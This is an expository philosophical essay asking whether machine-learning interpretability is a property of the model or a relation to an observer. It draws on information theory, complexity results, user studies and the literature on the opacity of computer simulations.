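# Is interpretability a property of a system or a relation between an observer and the system?

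## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Miller (2017) took this definition from Biran and Cotton in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work on explanation in philosophy and psychology. It has since spread through artificial intelligence research, often with "human" in place of "observer", and *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) counts it among the most quoted definitions. A "decision" here is any output of a model, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. Interpretability matters most in machine learning, where a computer fits a model's internal numbers to data and nobody writes the resulting procedure. Under this definition, the same model could be interpretable to one observer and a black box to another, although people commonly sort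 models into these two groups much as they might sort them by size.

A bank might decide on loans with a one-line program that approves a loan when 2s − 5d − 10m is greater than zero and otherwise refuses it. A credit analyst reads the line and, for an applicant with s = 50, d = 13 and m = 3, calculates 5 and predicts an approval. The applicant reads the same line but cannot predict the decision, because nobody has told her that s is her salary in thousands, d her debts in thousands and m the number of payments she has missed. Once she knows this, she can predict as well as the analyst, though the program has not changed. Does "interpretable" describe the program, or the program together with a reader?

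Anyone who thinks interpretability is a property of the system can point out that one sentence of help was enough. If the bank had used a neural network with a million learned numbers, a key to the inputs would not have helped either reader very much. The one-line formula had some feature that made it easy to understand, and it had that feature before the applicant got her key. Much of the dispute is about how to reconcile these two observations.

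### Properties and relations

A brick's mass depends only on the brick itself, while its weight also depends on the planet it sits on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) uses mass and weight to introduce the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. It also gives a test from the philosopher David Lewis, which says that every perfect duplicate of a thing shares its intrinsic properties, wherever the duplicate is. A duplicate brick on the Moon has the same mass but a different weight.

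On the relational view, a system is interpretable to a particular observer, just as a substance is toxic to a particular organism and a marking is visible to a particular viewer. Dark chocolate is toxic to dogs at doses that are harmless to people, and some flower markings are visible to bees but not to us. This dependence is easy to miss because "toxic" and "visible" can be used like "heavy" and "square", without naming the organism or viewer.

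A property can be both relational and intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of having longer legs than arms, which is a relation between a person's own parts. A model's sparsity, meaning how many of its numbers are zero, is similar because it depends only on the model's parts. The question here is whether interpretability involves a relation to someone outside the model.

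The unfilled place can also be filled in the term itself. "Toxic to dogs" is true of every duplicate of the chocolate bar, including one on an island without dogs. Colour raises the same issue. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which an object has a colour only by standing in the right relation to a perceiver, commonly by being disposed to cause certain experiences in human beings. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition can be extrinsic, so that an object has it and a perfect duplicate lacks it. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* argues against McKitrick's case that some are, and defines a disposition by how the object would interact with another object under a certain condition. That definition includes the second object from the start, and a definition of a model's interpretability could reasonably include the reader in the same way.

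### Three positions

The intrinsic account holds that a model's own features, such as its size or sparsity, determine how interpretable it is. Researchers often speak this way about transparency, the openness of a model's workings to understanding. *what is interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes transparency as "normally seen as a more intrinsic property of a model". The account also fits the common engineering practice of building models that are simple from the outset, such as scoring systems short enough to memorise. It is easy to confuse with the "intrinsic paradigm" described in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024), whose followers believe that only models designed for explanation can be explained. Followers of the rival "post-hoc" paradigm believe that black boxes can be explained too. The two paradigms disagree about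 which models people can explain, and a follower of either could hold that an explanation is always an explanation to someone.

On the relational account, a system is interpretable only to a given observer, with given knowledge, abilities and questions. *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) defends this account, arguing from people's goals that intelligibility is "not an intrinsic property of a system". An engineer wants to repair or improve a face recognition system, a user wants to know when to rely on it, and a person whom the system identifies wants to know what about her picture made the difference. Each needs different information, and therefore a different kind of intelligibility. But these different goals show only that the value of understanding a system varies from person to person. Someone with an intrinsic account can accept that, since the value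 of a brick's mass also varies from person to person. The conclusion follows only because Zhou and Danks build people's goals into what they mean by "intelligible". The example of the applicant and her missing key supports the relational account more directly, because both readers have the same goal and their understanding still differs.

On a mixed view, interpretability is a relation that depends partly on the model's structure, and it behaves like a property once everyone has the same standard observer in mind. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) comes close to this view. It ties a predictor's degree of interpretability on a task to the capacity of "a given person", whom it calls a judge, to understand the decision process "simply and only by considering the predictor in itself".

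If a model's form alone determines how interpretable it is, one ranking of models from clear to opaque should hold for every observer. On the relational account, the ranking can reverse, so that one observer finds the first of two models clearer and another finds the second clearer. Such reversals are also possible on the mixed view, but they should be rare among similar observers, which would explain why people so often use "interpretable" as if it described the model alone.

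### What a relational claim has to specify

The question "Interpretable to whom?" is incomplete because naming a person doesn't specify which of her features affect interpretability. The four that matter most are what she knows, how much she can compute, what access she has to the system, and what she is asking about it.

An observer's knowledge includes what they know about the subject being modeled, as well as what the letters in a formula mean. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) considers a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can read and apply this rule, but it scores low on what the paper calls epistemic interpretability because it doesn't fit what people know about weather.

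Computing power matters even for a reader who knows everything relevant. The analyst can evaluate three terms in her head, would want a spreadsheet for three hundred, and could not work through a million by hand in any useful time. Research on robots and planning agents has long taken this limit into account. According to *Explicability?* (2018), an agent needs a model of its observer to behave interpretably, and that model includes the observer's computational capability, beliefs, and view of the agent's behavior.

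Access is what the observer may inspect: the program itself, only its answers, or only some of its answers. More access helps, but it is not enough on its own. In *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation*, a theoretical preprint that claims no empirical validation, Reynolds (2026) points out that an observer may have all of a model's weights (its learned numbers), activations (the values it computes on the way to an output) and training records without having decided which question to answer with them.

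The question being asked also needs to be specified. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) contrasts a regulator who wants to know why a bank denied one person a loan with a data scientist debugging the model and a manager using it to make a business decision. Even a single "why" question can be ambiguous. Miller reviews evidence that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. If someone asks why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. That answer does not explain why the program chose "beetle" rather than the name of another insect, because other insects also have six legs.

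Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, put the observer and the goal on a similar list and add the complexity of the model and the structure of the explanation. A relational account has to include these last two factors, because an account that mentioned only the observer could not explain why neither the analyst nor the applicant can understand the million-number network.

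### What the observer may be uncertain about

Observers can be uncertain about three things: a model's outputs on the inputs in front of them, its outputs on counterfactual inputs (altered versions of those inputs), and the internal mechanism that produces the outputs. In the loan example, the applicant may know that the program approves her but not whether it would still approve her after a fourth missed payment. It would not, because her score would fall from 5 to −5. She may also not know the mechanism, in which the program multiplies, subtracts and compares the result with zero.

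An observer can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. A clerk with a list of last year's decisions can look up every output on the list without knowing what decision a changed application would get. Someone may also know the outputs for all possible inputs without knowing the mechanism. Zhou and Danks give the example of the function x² − y², which infinitely many algorithms compute. One program might square both numbers and subtract, while another might multiply x + y by x − y. Their outputs are identical, so an observer can't tell which program is running by testing inputs and outputs. Reynolds states the general condition that an observer can work out the answer to her question from what she can see only if the answer is the same in every state of the system that would look the same to her. Someone can also know the mechanism without knowing the outputs, such as a person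 who has a complete printout of a large network but no computer.

So whether a model counts as intelligible depends on which uncertainty is in question. Zhou and Danks wrote in 2020 that test queries could make even deep networks intelligible to people who only need to know which inputs make a difference, but that the causal workings of the same networks were "almost never" intelligible with the methods of the time. Definitions of interpretability differ in the same way. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) gives the common definition, which is about understanding the cause of a decision, and another, which defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. The clerk with the list meets the second definition for last year's cases but is far from meeting the first.

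### Entropy and information gain

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, supplies a measure of uncertainty that fits the relational account well. Let Y be an output that the observer does not yet know, and p(y) the probability she gives to each possible value. Her entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

the average uncertainty about the outcome, in bits. Suppose the bank approves half of all applicants and the applicant knows nothing else. Approval and refusal each have probability 0.5, and her entropy is exactly 1 bit, as for the toss of a fair coin.

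Now the analyst gives her a rule of thumb, R: expect approval if your debts are less than a third of your salary. Suppose that the rule is right nine times in ten, whichever answer it gives. The entropy that remains is the conditional entropy, an average over the things the rule might tell her:

H(Y|R) = Σ p(r) H(Y|R = r).

Here both cases leave her 90% sure, so her remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.469 bits. Her uncertainty started at 1 bit, so the information gain is 0.531 bits. Almost half of the original uncertainty remains even though she is 90% sure. A rule that was right 99 times in 100 would leave 0.081 bits.

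The average gain, H(Y) − H(Y|R), is the mutual information between the output and the rule, written I(Y;R). It is never negative, but a single piece of news can still increase uncertainty. An observer who was 90% sure of approval, and then learns something that lowers this to 50%, goes from 0.469 bits of entropy to 1 bit. Y can also be the output for a counterfactual input, or the mechanism. An observer who knows that a program computes x² − y², and thinks the two algorithms above equally likely, has zero entropy about the outputs and 1 bit about the mechanism.

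These probabilities belong to an observer, so the measure suits the relational account, but it idealises her in one respect. Shannon's quantities are calculated as if an observer knew every consequence of what she has learned, however long it would take her to work out. If the applicant has the formula, the key and her own figures, her conditional entropy is zero even if she cannot multiply, because those together determine the answer. This hardly matters for a one-line program. But for a network with a million numbers, or a program whose author set out to conceal its workings, mutual information can be at its maximum while the observer understands nothing.

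### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful when it agrees with what actually produces the model's behaviour. Faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model, and it doesn't depend on an observer. The printed formula is a completely faithful account of the bank's program, but without the key it gives the applicant no information about her own case. The rule of thumb gives her 0.531 bits but is unfaithful, because the program has no threshold at a third of salary and the rule leaves out missed payments. *Explanation for Whom?* makes a complementary criticism of research practice, that faithfulness describes how an explanation relates to a model but tells us little about how it relates to the question someone asked.

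Authors differ on what makes an explanation faithful. Madsen and colleagues take "faithful" to mean true to the model's behaviour, and under that wording a rule that predicted every output correctly might count as faithful even if it misdescribed the mechanism. A justification, in Miller's sense, gives reasons why a decision is a good one without necessarily describing how the system reached it, so it need not be faithful to either the behaviour or the mechanism. For example, a bank's letter about responsible lending can be a sound justification for refusing a loan and have nothing to do with the formula that produced the refusal.

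Zhou and Danks accept that, on their account, false statements can sometimes make a system more intelligible. They regard this as a merit because a simplified description does a user no harm if it goes wrong only in conditions she never meets. That seems right, but the user rarely knows which conditions those are, and she cannot tell from how certain she feels. Suppose the applicant feels 90% sure of each prediction, but the rule is right only half the time. By her own probabilities, she has gained 0.531 bits of information. But if we score each prediction by −log₂ of the probability she gave to what the program actually did, her average is 1.74 bits. This is worse than the 1 bit she would have scored by giving each outcome a probability of 50%.

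## Sparse linear models and small decision trees: transparency as a property of the model

The applicant's rule of thumb was informative but unfaithful. If a model is small enough, people don't need a rule of thumb because they can read the model itself, and no description of a model is more faithful than its own formula. The intrinsic account is most convincing for such models. A sparse linear model adds up a few weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, as the bank's one-line program does. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the input, in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision.

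The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that agreed with the black box everywhere could replace it. She proposed constraining the form of the model from the start. But she also called interpretability domain-specific, with no all-purpose definition, and her constraints are meant to make a model useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. So even a leading advocate of building transparency into models described interpretability in rather relational terms. For example, a sum of five pixels from a photograph would make sense to nobody, even though it has the same form as a sum of five test results that may make sense to a doctor.

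Researchers still make this argument. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) prefer models that are "transparent by design" because the explanation then represents the model's logic exactly. Other researchers have applied the idea to language models by training transformers in which most weights are zero.

People also rank whole types of model this way. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, cite a 2007 paper by Kotsiantis as an example of treating interpretability as an inherent attribute. Kotsiantis rated decision trees and rule learners as naturally easy to interpret. He rated neural networks as very poor, along with k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by looking up the most similar old ones. Yet Billa and colleagues include k-nearest neighbours among the interpretable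 methods they compare. This disagreement would be surprising if interpretability were as plain a feature of a model as its size. It arises partly because "transparent" has several meanings.

### Lipton's three notions

Lipton (2016) distinguished three kinds of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once and work through every calculation from input to prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, and we have it if we can prove, for example, that training will reach a unique solution.

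The definition of simulatability already refers to a person. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but adds that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That range is wide, since ten terms and ten thousand terms are three orders of magnitude apart, but a network with a million weights is still too large for anyone to simulate. Someone with an intrinsic account could treat the human limit as a constant and call any model smaller than that limit transparent.

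The size of a tree can mean its number of nodes or the length of the path from the first question to a decision. Lipton points out that the number of nodes can grow much faster than the path. A tree six questions deep can have 127 nodes and a tree twenty questions deep can have about two million, but even the larger tree reaches a decision in at most twenty questions. An applicant can therefore check her own refusal in minutes with either tree, but an auditor who wants to know everyone the larger tree would refuse can't find out by following a single path.

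Decomposability also depends on the reader, because parts that are intuitive to one reader may not be to another. Lipton's example of an intuitive part is a tree node that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. If the applicant hadn't known what her three numbers meant, she could still have simulated the bank's program, but its parts would have meant nothing to her. Lipton also warns that parts that seem intuitive can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

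Algorithmic transparency comes closest to an intrinsic property, because whether training leads to a unique solution doesn't depend on the observer. But it helps least with questions about a particular decision, and a linear model with a million weights can have it in full. It does explain the disagreement about k-nearest neighbours. Billa and colleagues label each method with one of Lipton's notions, putting k-nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency, decision trees under simulatability and linear regression under decomposability.

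Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs could be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is a good objection to ranking models by type, but a weaker objection to the view that interpretability is a property of the model, because that view can count size as part of a model's form.

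### Interpretability as simplicity of assumptions

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Luigi Scorzato makes the most careful attempt to define interpretability without reference to a person. He starts from the usual definition, understanding the cause of a decision, and argues that the causes of a model's predictions are exactly the assumptions needed to reproduce them. He does not require anyone to follow the internal steps, because scientists cannot do that for most of their best theories either. Computers run millions of operations to derive predictions from a few equations, and in his view a scientist who understands the equations understands the cause.

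A model is then interpretable to the extent that its assumptions are simple. Scorzato defines the epistemic complexity of a model M as

C(M) = min |F|,

where F ranges over all formulations, in any language, of the assumptions needed to derive the model's available results, and |F| is the length of a formulation. Interpretability is the inverse, 1/C(M). He estimates that a typical scientific model, together with the background science it relies on, takes somewhere between 100 and 10,000 characters. A modern deep network typically has billions of parameters. They all count because nobody has found simple rules that make a network's outputs independent of details such as its starting weights.

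This definition deals well with the applicant's missing key. It requires the assumptions to include whatever connects the model's terms to measurable quantities, so a formula without its key is an incomplete statement of the model. On this view, the key gave the applicant a missing part of the bank's program but did not make the program more interpretable. The definition can also accommodate the weather rule about odd and even days, which is very short but implausible, because Scorzato could fairly say that people understand the rule but don't believe it.

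The definition is harder to apply to networks. If someone found simple rules for training, every estimate of a network's complexity would fall, even though the networks had not changed. Scorzato can reply that the minimal length was small all along. But then nobody knows how interpretable any network is, since, as he notes, there is no general way to tell whether a formulation is the shortest possible.

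### Does simplicity depend on the language?

The length of a description obviously depends on the language. The standard way to limit the damage comes from Kolmogorov complexity, K_L(x), the length of the shortest program in language L that produces x. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where the constant c depends on A and B but not on x. The reason is that a program in A can begin with a translator for B and continue in B, so that it never costs more than the translator's length to switch.

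Suppose the translators between A and B take 1,000 characters each, and two models take 200 and 500 characters in A. In B they could take 900 and 300, which reverses their order. But if the shortest description of a network takes ten billion characters in A, it will still take about ten billion in any language with translators that short. So the constant matters when we compare a small tree with a small linear model, but hardly matters when we compare either with a large network.

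Even the large gap is guaranteed to remain after a change of language only if the translator is short. Someone can design a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole network. The translator then has to contain the network, which makes c about ten billion, so the inequality still holds but no longer rules anything out. Scorzato accepts that the constant makes the usual theorem too weak for choosing between models, and relies instead on the requirement of measurable quantities.

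Scorzato's example is a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. We can describe each picture by a coordinate ξ₀, which is near 0 if the network confidently labels it a cat and near 1 if it confidently labels it a dog. The whole network then reduces to one rule: cat if ξ₀ < 1/2, and dog otherwise. But ξ₀ is essentially the network's last layer renamed, and Scorzato objects that nobody can measure it. He doesn't count a quantity as measurable if it can confidently take different values for imperceptibly different data. In adversarial examples, an alteration too small to see changes the network's output, and it can move ξ₀ from almost 0 to almost 1. He claims to have shown only that this easy trick fails, not that no short and measurable formulation exists.

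Scorzato sets the precision, and so what counts as imperceptible, by human sensitivity. A machine that reads exact pixel values can tell the two pictures apart, and it can measure ξ₀ as well as it can measure anything else about them. As he says, his measure does not depend on an individual's skill or on an arbitrary choice of language, but it still depends on the senses of a standard human being. This looks to me like the mixed view, though he starts from the intrinsic one.

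The notation of a small model also matters to its reader. The bank's formula takes one line if we may add and multiply. If we may only compare one input at a time with a number, as in an ordinary decision tree, we need many branches to approximate it. For the rule "approve if exactly one of the two partners has a job", a tree needs three questions, while no weighted sum with a single threshold can express it. Scorzato's minimum over all languages allows each rule its best notation, but a given reader may be comfortable with only one notation.

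### The copied network

Scorzato also argues against defining interpretability in terms of a user at all. In 2016 Kim, Khanna and Koyejo called a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, which is close to simulatability. Scorzato objects that this definition fails whether or not the user is allowed tools. With tools, she can run an identical copy of the network, so every network is perfectly interpretable. Without them, most of modern science is uninterpretable, because nobody gets far with it unaided.

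This is a problem for a definition that doesn't specify the tools. A relational account can solve it by specifying them as part of the observer's computing power and access. Scorzato in effect concedes this when he says that the definition was unambiguous in image recognition, where it first appeared, because everyone assumed that the user's tool was human vision.

Someone with a copy of the network can predict its outputs by running it, but the copy doesn't give her answers to most other questions. Suppose the network has 60 yes-or-no inputs and she wants to know the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval. She can run the copy on one altered application after another, but there are 2⁶⁰ possible applications, which is more than a billion billion.

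### How hard a model is to question

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measured this difficulty by how much work any algorithm, rather than a person, must do to answer questions about a model. Their models take n yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. Perceptrons are linear models with a threshold. Free binary decision diagrams generalise decision trees by letting branches rejoin, though no path may repeat a question. Multilayer perceptrons are neural networks with at least one layer between input and output.

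One class of models is strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. In the table below, inputs are "sufficient" if their values guarantee the output whatever the values of the other inputs.

| Question about an input | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
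| Are these particular inputs sufficient for the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Are any k or fewer inputs sufficient? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, the usual standard for calling a problem tractable. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of the other classes, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for someone who could solve every NP problem instantly. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, which can be much harder than finding one.

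A small example shows why the ranking of perceptrons and trees reverses. Suppose a bank gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant with all four has 10 points. To find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees approval, we add them in order of points, starting with the highest. The job alone guarantees only 4 points, but the job and the home guarantee 7. The same ordering gives the smallest change that would lead to a refusal. Losing the job leaves 6 points, still enough for approval, and losing the home as well leaves 3. Barceló and colleagues prove that this shortcut works for every perceptron.

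There is no such shortcut for counting in a linear model. If we know only that someone has a job, we can list the 8 combinations of the other three facts and find that 6 lead to approval. With 60 unknown facts and arbitrary weights, exact counting becomes as hard as counting the solutions of a knapsack problem, which are the selections of items that fit within a weight limit. Counting is easy in a tree. We start at the final decisions and work back, and at each question we average the approval rates of the two branches, or use the rate of a single branch if we already know the answer.

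Finding the smallest sufficient set is the hard problem for trees. The facts tested on the path to a decision are always sufficient, but some may be unnecessary. Suppose a tree first tests an applicant's job, then tests on both branches whether she owns a home, and leads to approval whenever she does. Her path includes both facts, though owning a home is enough. In a large tree, such redundancies may be spread over distant branches, and Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

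So two observers with different questions should rank the same two classes differently. Someone who wants the shortest valid reason for a decision is better off with a perceptron, while someone who wants an exact approval rate is better off with a tree. The relational account predicts this kind of reversal. But the reversal does not depend on anyone's skill, and a defender of the intrinsic account can say that "easy to count for" is a property that a class of models has by itself, as "toxic to dogs" is a property of chocolate. The defender does have to give up a single ranking, though part of it survives, because multilayer networks never do better than perceptrons or trees on any of the four questions, and their only tie is with perceptrons on counting. That tie is a little misleading, because efficient algorithms can count exactly for perceptrons with small whole-number weights and approximately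 for perceptrons with any weights, but under standard assumptions they can do neither for multilayer networks.

Depth also matters. Barceló and colleagues use a finer scale of difficulty to show that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for a certain kind of network with 36 layers than for the same kind with 6. This result assumes that the scale's levels are distinct, which has not been proved.

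Later work has added evidence for both sides. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) studies questions such as "would I still get this result even if much more about me were different?", and again finds them easier to answer for perceptrons and decision diagrams than for multilayer networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations restricted to realistic inputs, with a second model judging which inputs are realistic. If that second model is a multilayer network, it largely determines how hard the questions are to answer, even when the model under study is a perceptron or a decision diagram. I think this result is more awkward for the intrinsic account than the change of ranking. The perceptron is the same, but a question about it has become harder because the observer will consider only realistic alternatives.

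These results concern the worst case and how difficulty grows with size, so they don't show how hard a particular model with four inputs is to interpret. Barceló and colleagues offer their measure as a formal counterpart to folk wisdom, not as the definitive notion of interpretability. They also leave out the simplest question, what the model will output for a given input. A computer can answer that quickly for all three classes, but people can't.

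### Tests with people

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people on the Prolific website to work out a model's output for one input by following written steps, with a calculator if they liked. Participants then had to give the output for a slightly altered input. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (linear models whose total goes through a curve to give a probability) and neural networks with a single hidden layer of three nodes. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would be right about half the time.

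For the original input, participants were right in 717 of 930 cases with trees (77%), 592 with logistic regression (64%) and 556 with neural networks (60%). For the altered input, they were right in 719 (77%), 579 (62%) and 499 (54%). If errors were equally common in both directions, the altered-input results correspond to an information gain of about 0.23 bits for trees and 0.004 bits for the networks, out of a possible 1 bit. The results matched the folk ranking, and even a network with three hidden nodes barely helped these participants predict the effect of a change.

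Slack and colleagues also proposed counting the operations needed to run the model on an input, a measure that doesn't depend on the reader. One of their trees needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, whose path is twice as long. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. This is good evidence for the intrinsic account, or at least for a mixed view in which the reader is an average adult with a calculator. However, Slack and colleagues cite six earlier studies by Lage and colleagues, with 150 people in each, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down but had no significant connection with their accuracy.

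The operation count also depends on the reader. In the logistic regression task, the last step was to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−t)), where t is the total, and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. A reader who knows some algebra will see that this happens exactly when t is at least zero, so she can skip that calculation and use the same model with fewer operations. The experiment could not detect differences in subject knowledge either, because the researchers deliberately used artificial data with inputs called a, b and c.

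*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, that varied the display while keeping the predictions the same. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden, which made four groups. The two-input formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price. In the first experiment, each of the four groups had about 250 people, and a fifth group had no model.

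People who could see the two-input formula were clearly the best at predicting what the model would say (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). Surprisingly, people who could see the eight-input formula were the worst, behind even the groups who saw no formula and learned from examples alone. A sum of eight terms is still sparse by any ordinary count. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the same thing happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices and 750 new participants. An intrinsic account can explain why two terms are easier than eight, but it has more trouble explaining why eight visible terms are worse than eight hidden ones, unless it brings in the limits of human attention.

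Being able to predict the model did not make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, people given the clear two-input model followed it no more closely than people given the hidden eight-input model followed theirs (p = 0.5), although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. The experimenters then included an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula prices at about $1.5 million because it doesn't include the number of bedrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003).

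This was probably because the numbers distracted them from the apartment. The gap did not appear in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, but largely disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. So the visible formula made people less uncertain about what the model would output but, if anything, slower to notice that the output was unreasonable. Defenders of a relational account have to separate predicting a model's output from noticing when it is unreasonable, and defenders of an intrinsic account who promise "transparency" in general have to specify which of the two it helps with.

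Neither set of experiments directly tests whether different kinds of observer rank models differently. The participants were laypeople, and the researchers compared their results across models and displays, not by expertise. The results are also several years old, and anyone repeating the experiments now would have to decide whether participants could use a chatbot for the arithmetic, which is a more practical form of the copied network problem.

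### Counting coefficients and nodes

Researchers still use simple counts instead of such tests. In 2026, Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods on 216 data sets and measured interpretability by counting the non-zero coefficients in linear models and the nodes in trees. They limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of 6 because, they said, deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes and are hard to interpret. They also found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity take significantly longer to train, and called the extra time an "interpretability tax".

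The counts are properties of the model, but their justification is relational. Billa and colleagues describe them as bounds on the cognitive effort needed to understand a model. They use them only within a family of models, because they see no consistent and objective way to compare a tree with a linear formula. Comparing models within a family seems sensible, since it is hard to imagine a reader who would find a tree less clear after we removed branches without changing its outputs.

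Even within a model family, though, counting the terms leaves out what they mean. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* suggests that people may have found a price formula based on bathrooms and square feet less intuitive than one based on bedrooms and bathrooms would have been, although both formulas have two coefficients.

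## Computer simulations: opacity defined relative to an agent

Some systems are hard to understand even for the people who wrote every line of them. HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, calculates the state of the atmosphere and oceans in half-hour steps. A run of 400 simulated years takes about seven million steps, each containing many smaller calculations. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) uses as its example a prediction that Gregory and Lowe made with HadCM3 in 2000, that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A climate scientist can explain the model's equations but cannot follow the whole calculation that led from them to 0.44.

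Scorzato's observer-free definition would make HadCM3 fairly interpretable, because its equations are short compared with a neural network's list of weights. Philosophers who study simulations usually call them opaque, and the definition that most of them start from mentions an observer. It comes from Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every element of the process that matters for knowledge of it. If E(P) is the set of relevant elements of a process P, and K(X, t) is everything X knows at t, then

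P is opaque to X at t if and only if E(P) ⊈ K(X, t),

which means that X is missing at least one relevant element.

The definition specifies a time because people learn. If the meanings of the letters count as relevant elements, the bank's one-line program was opaque to the applicant the day before she got her key but not the day after. The definition is also strict, since a process with a million relevant steps is opaque both to someone who knows all but one of them and to someone who knows none. Humphreys does, however, invite readers to define partial opacity for themselves.

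Humphreys adds a stronger notion for opacity that learning can't remove. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. The applicant's program was never essentially opaque to her, but Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings. Teamwork doesn't remove this opacity. The members of a large scientific collaboration may together know every step of an argument that no single member knows in full, but no group of people could work through a climate simulation this way.

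### Opaque to every human

When a climate simulation is opaque to every human being, saying "to humans" can seem pedantic, and people often leave it out. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call some algorithms "intrinsically interpretable", then explain that these are the ones whose decisions humans can understand. Beisbart notes that Humphreys also sometimes calls simulations opaque without saying to whom, and suggests reading him as meaning opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability.

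If a simulation is opaque to every human, so is every perfect duplicate of it, just as a perfect duplicate of something toxic to dogs is also toxic to dogs. But "opaque to every human" still refers to the observers. We can usually leave them out because people are so alike in this respect that no one is an exception.

People's abilities do change, however. Humphreys says that if mathematicians invented new functions that solved a simulation's equations exactly, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. The equations would be the same, and only human knowledge would have grown. Someone with an intrinsic account could fairly answer that scientists would then be using a different process, with one formula in place of seven million steps, but they would be conceding that the opacity was never in the equations.

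What is impossible for a human also depends on which tools she may use. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) takes Humphreys's "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limits on time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can reduce what is essentially opaque. Beisbart leaves open whether the agent could be a scientist together with her computer. As with the copied network, the relation is well defined only once someone has specified the tools.

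### Which elements are relevant?

Humphreys says little about what makes an element relevant, except that it depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. Beisbart argues that this vagueness makes the definition hard to apply to simulations. If an element is something large, such as the state of the climate at the end of each simulated year, a long run has only 400 of them, and a scientist can look at them all. If an element is a single addition, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, the simulation may not count as opaque.

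In 2018, Durán and Formanek proposed a revised definition, on which a simulation is opaque if people cannot check by hand that its results follow from its assumptions. Beisbart accepts that this avoids the dilemma but thinks it misses part of what people mean by opacity. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant calculation in a run. She might still be unable to say why a variable passed 1 at a certain step, because she can know the earlier values without seeing which of them were responsible. She might also have no idea what would have happened if one calculation had gone differently. In the terms used earlier, Susan is certain about the outputs and the individual steps but very uncertain about counterfactual inputs.

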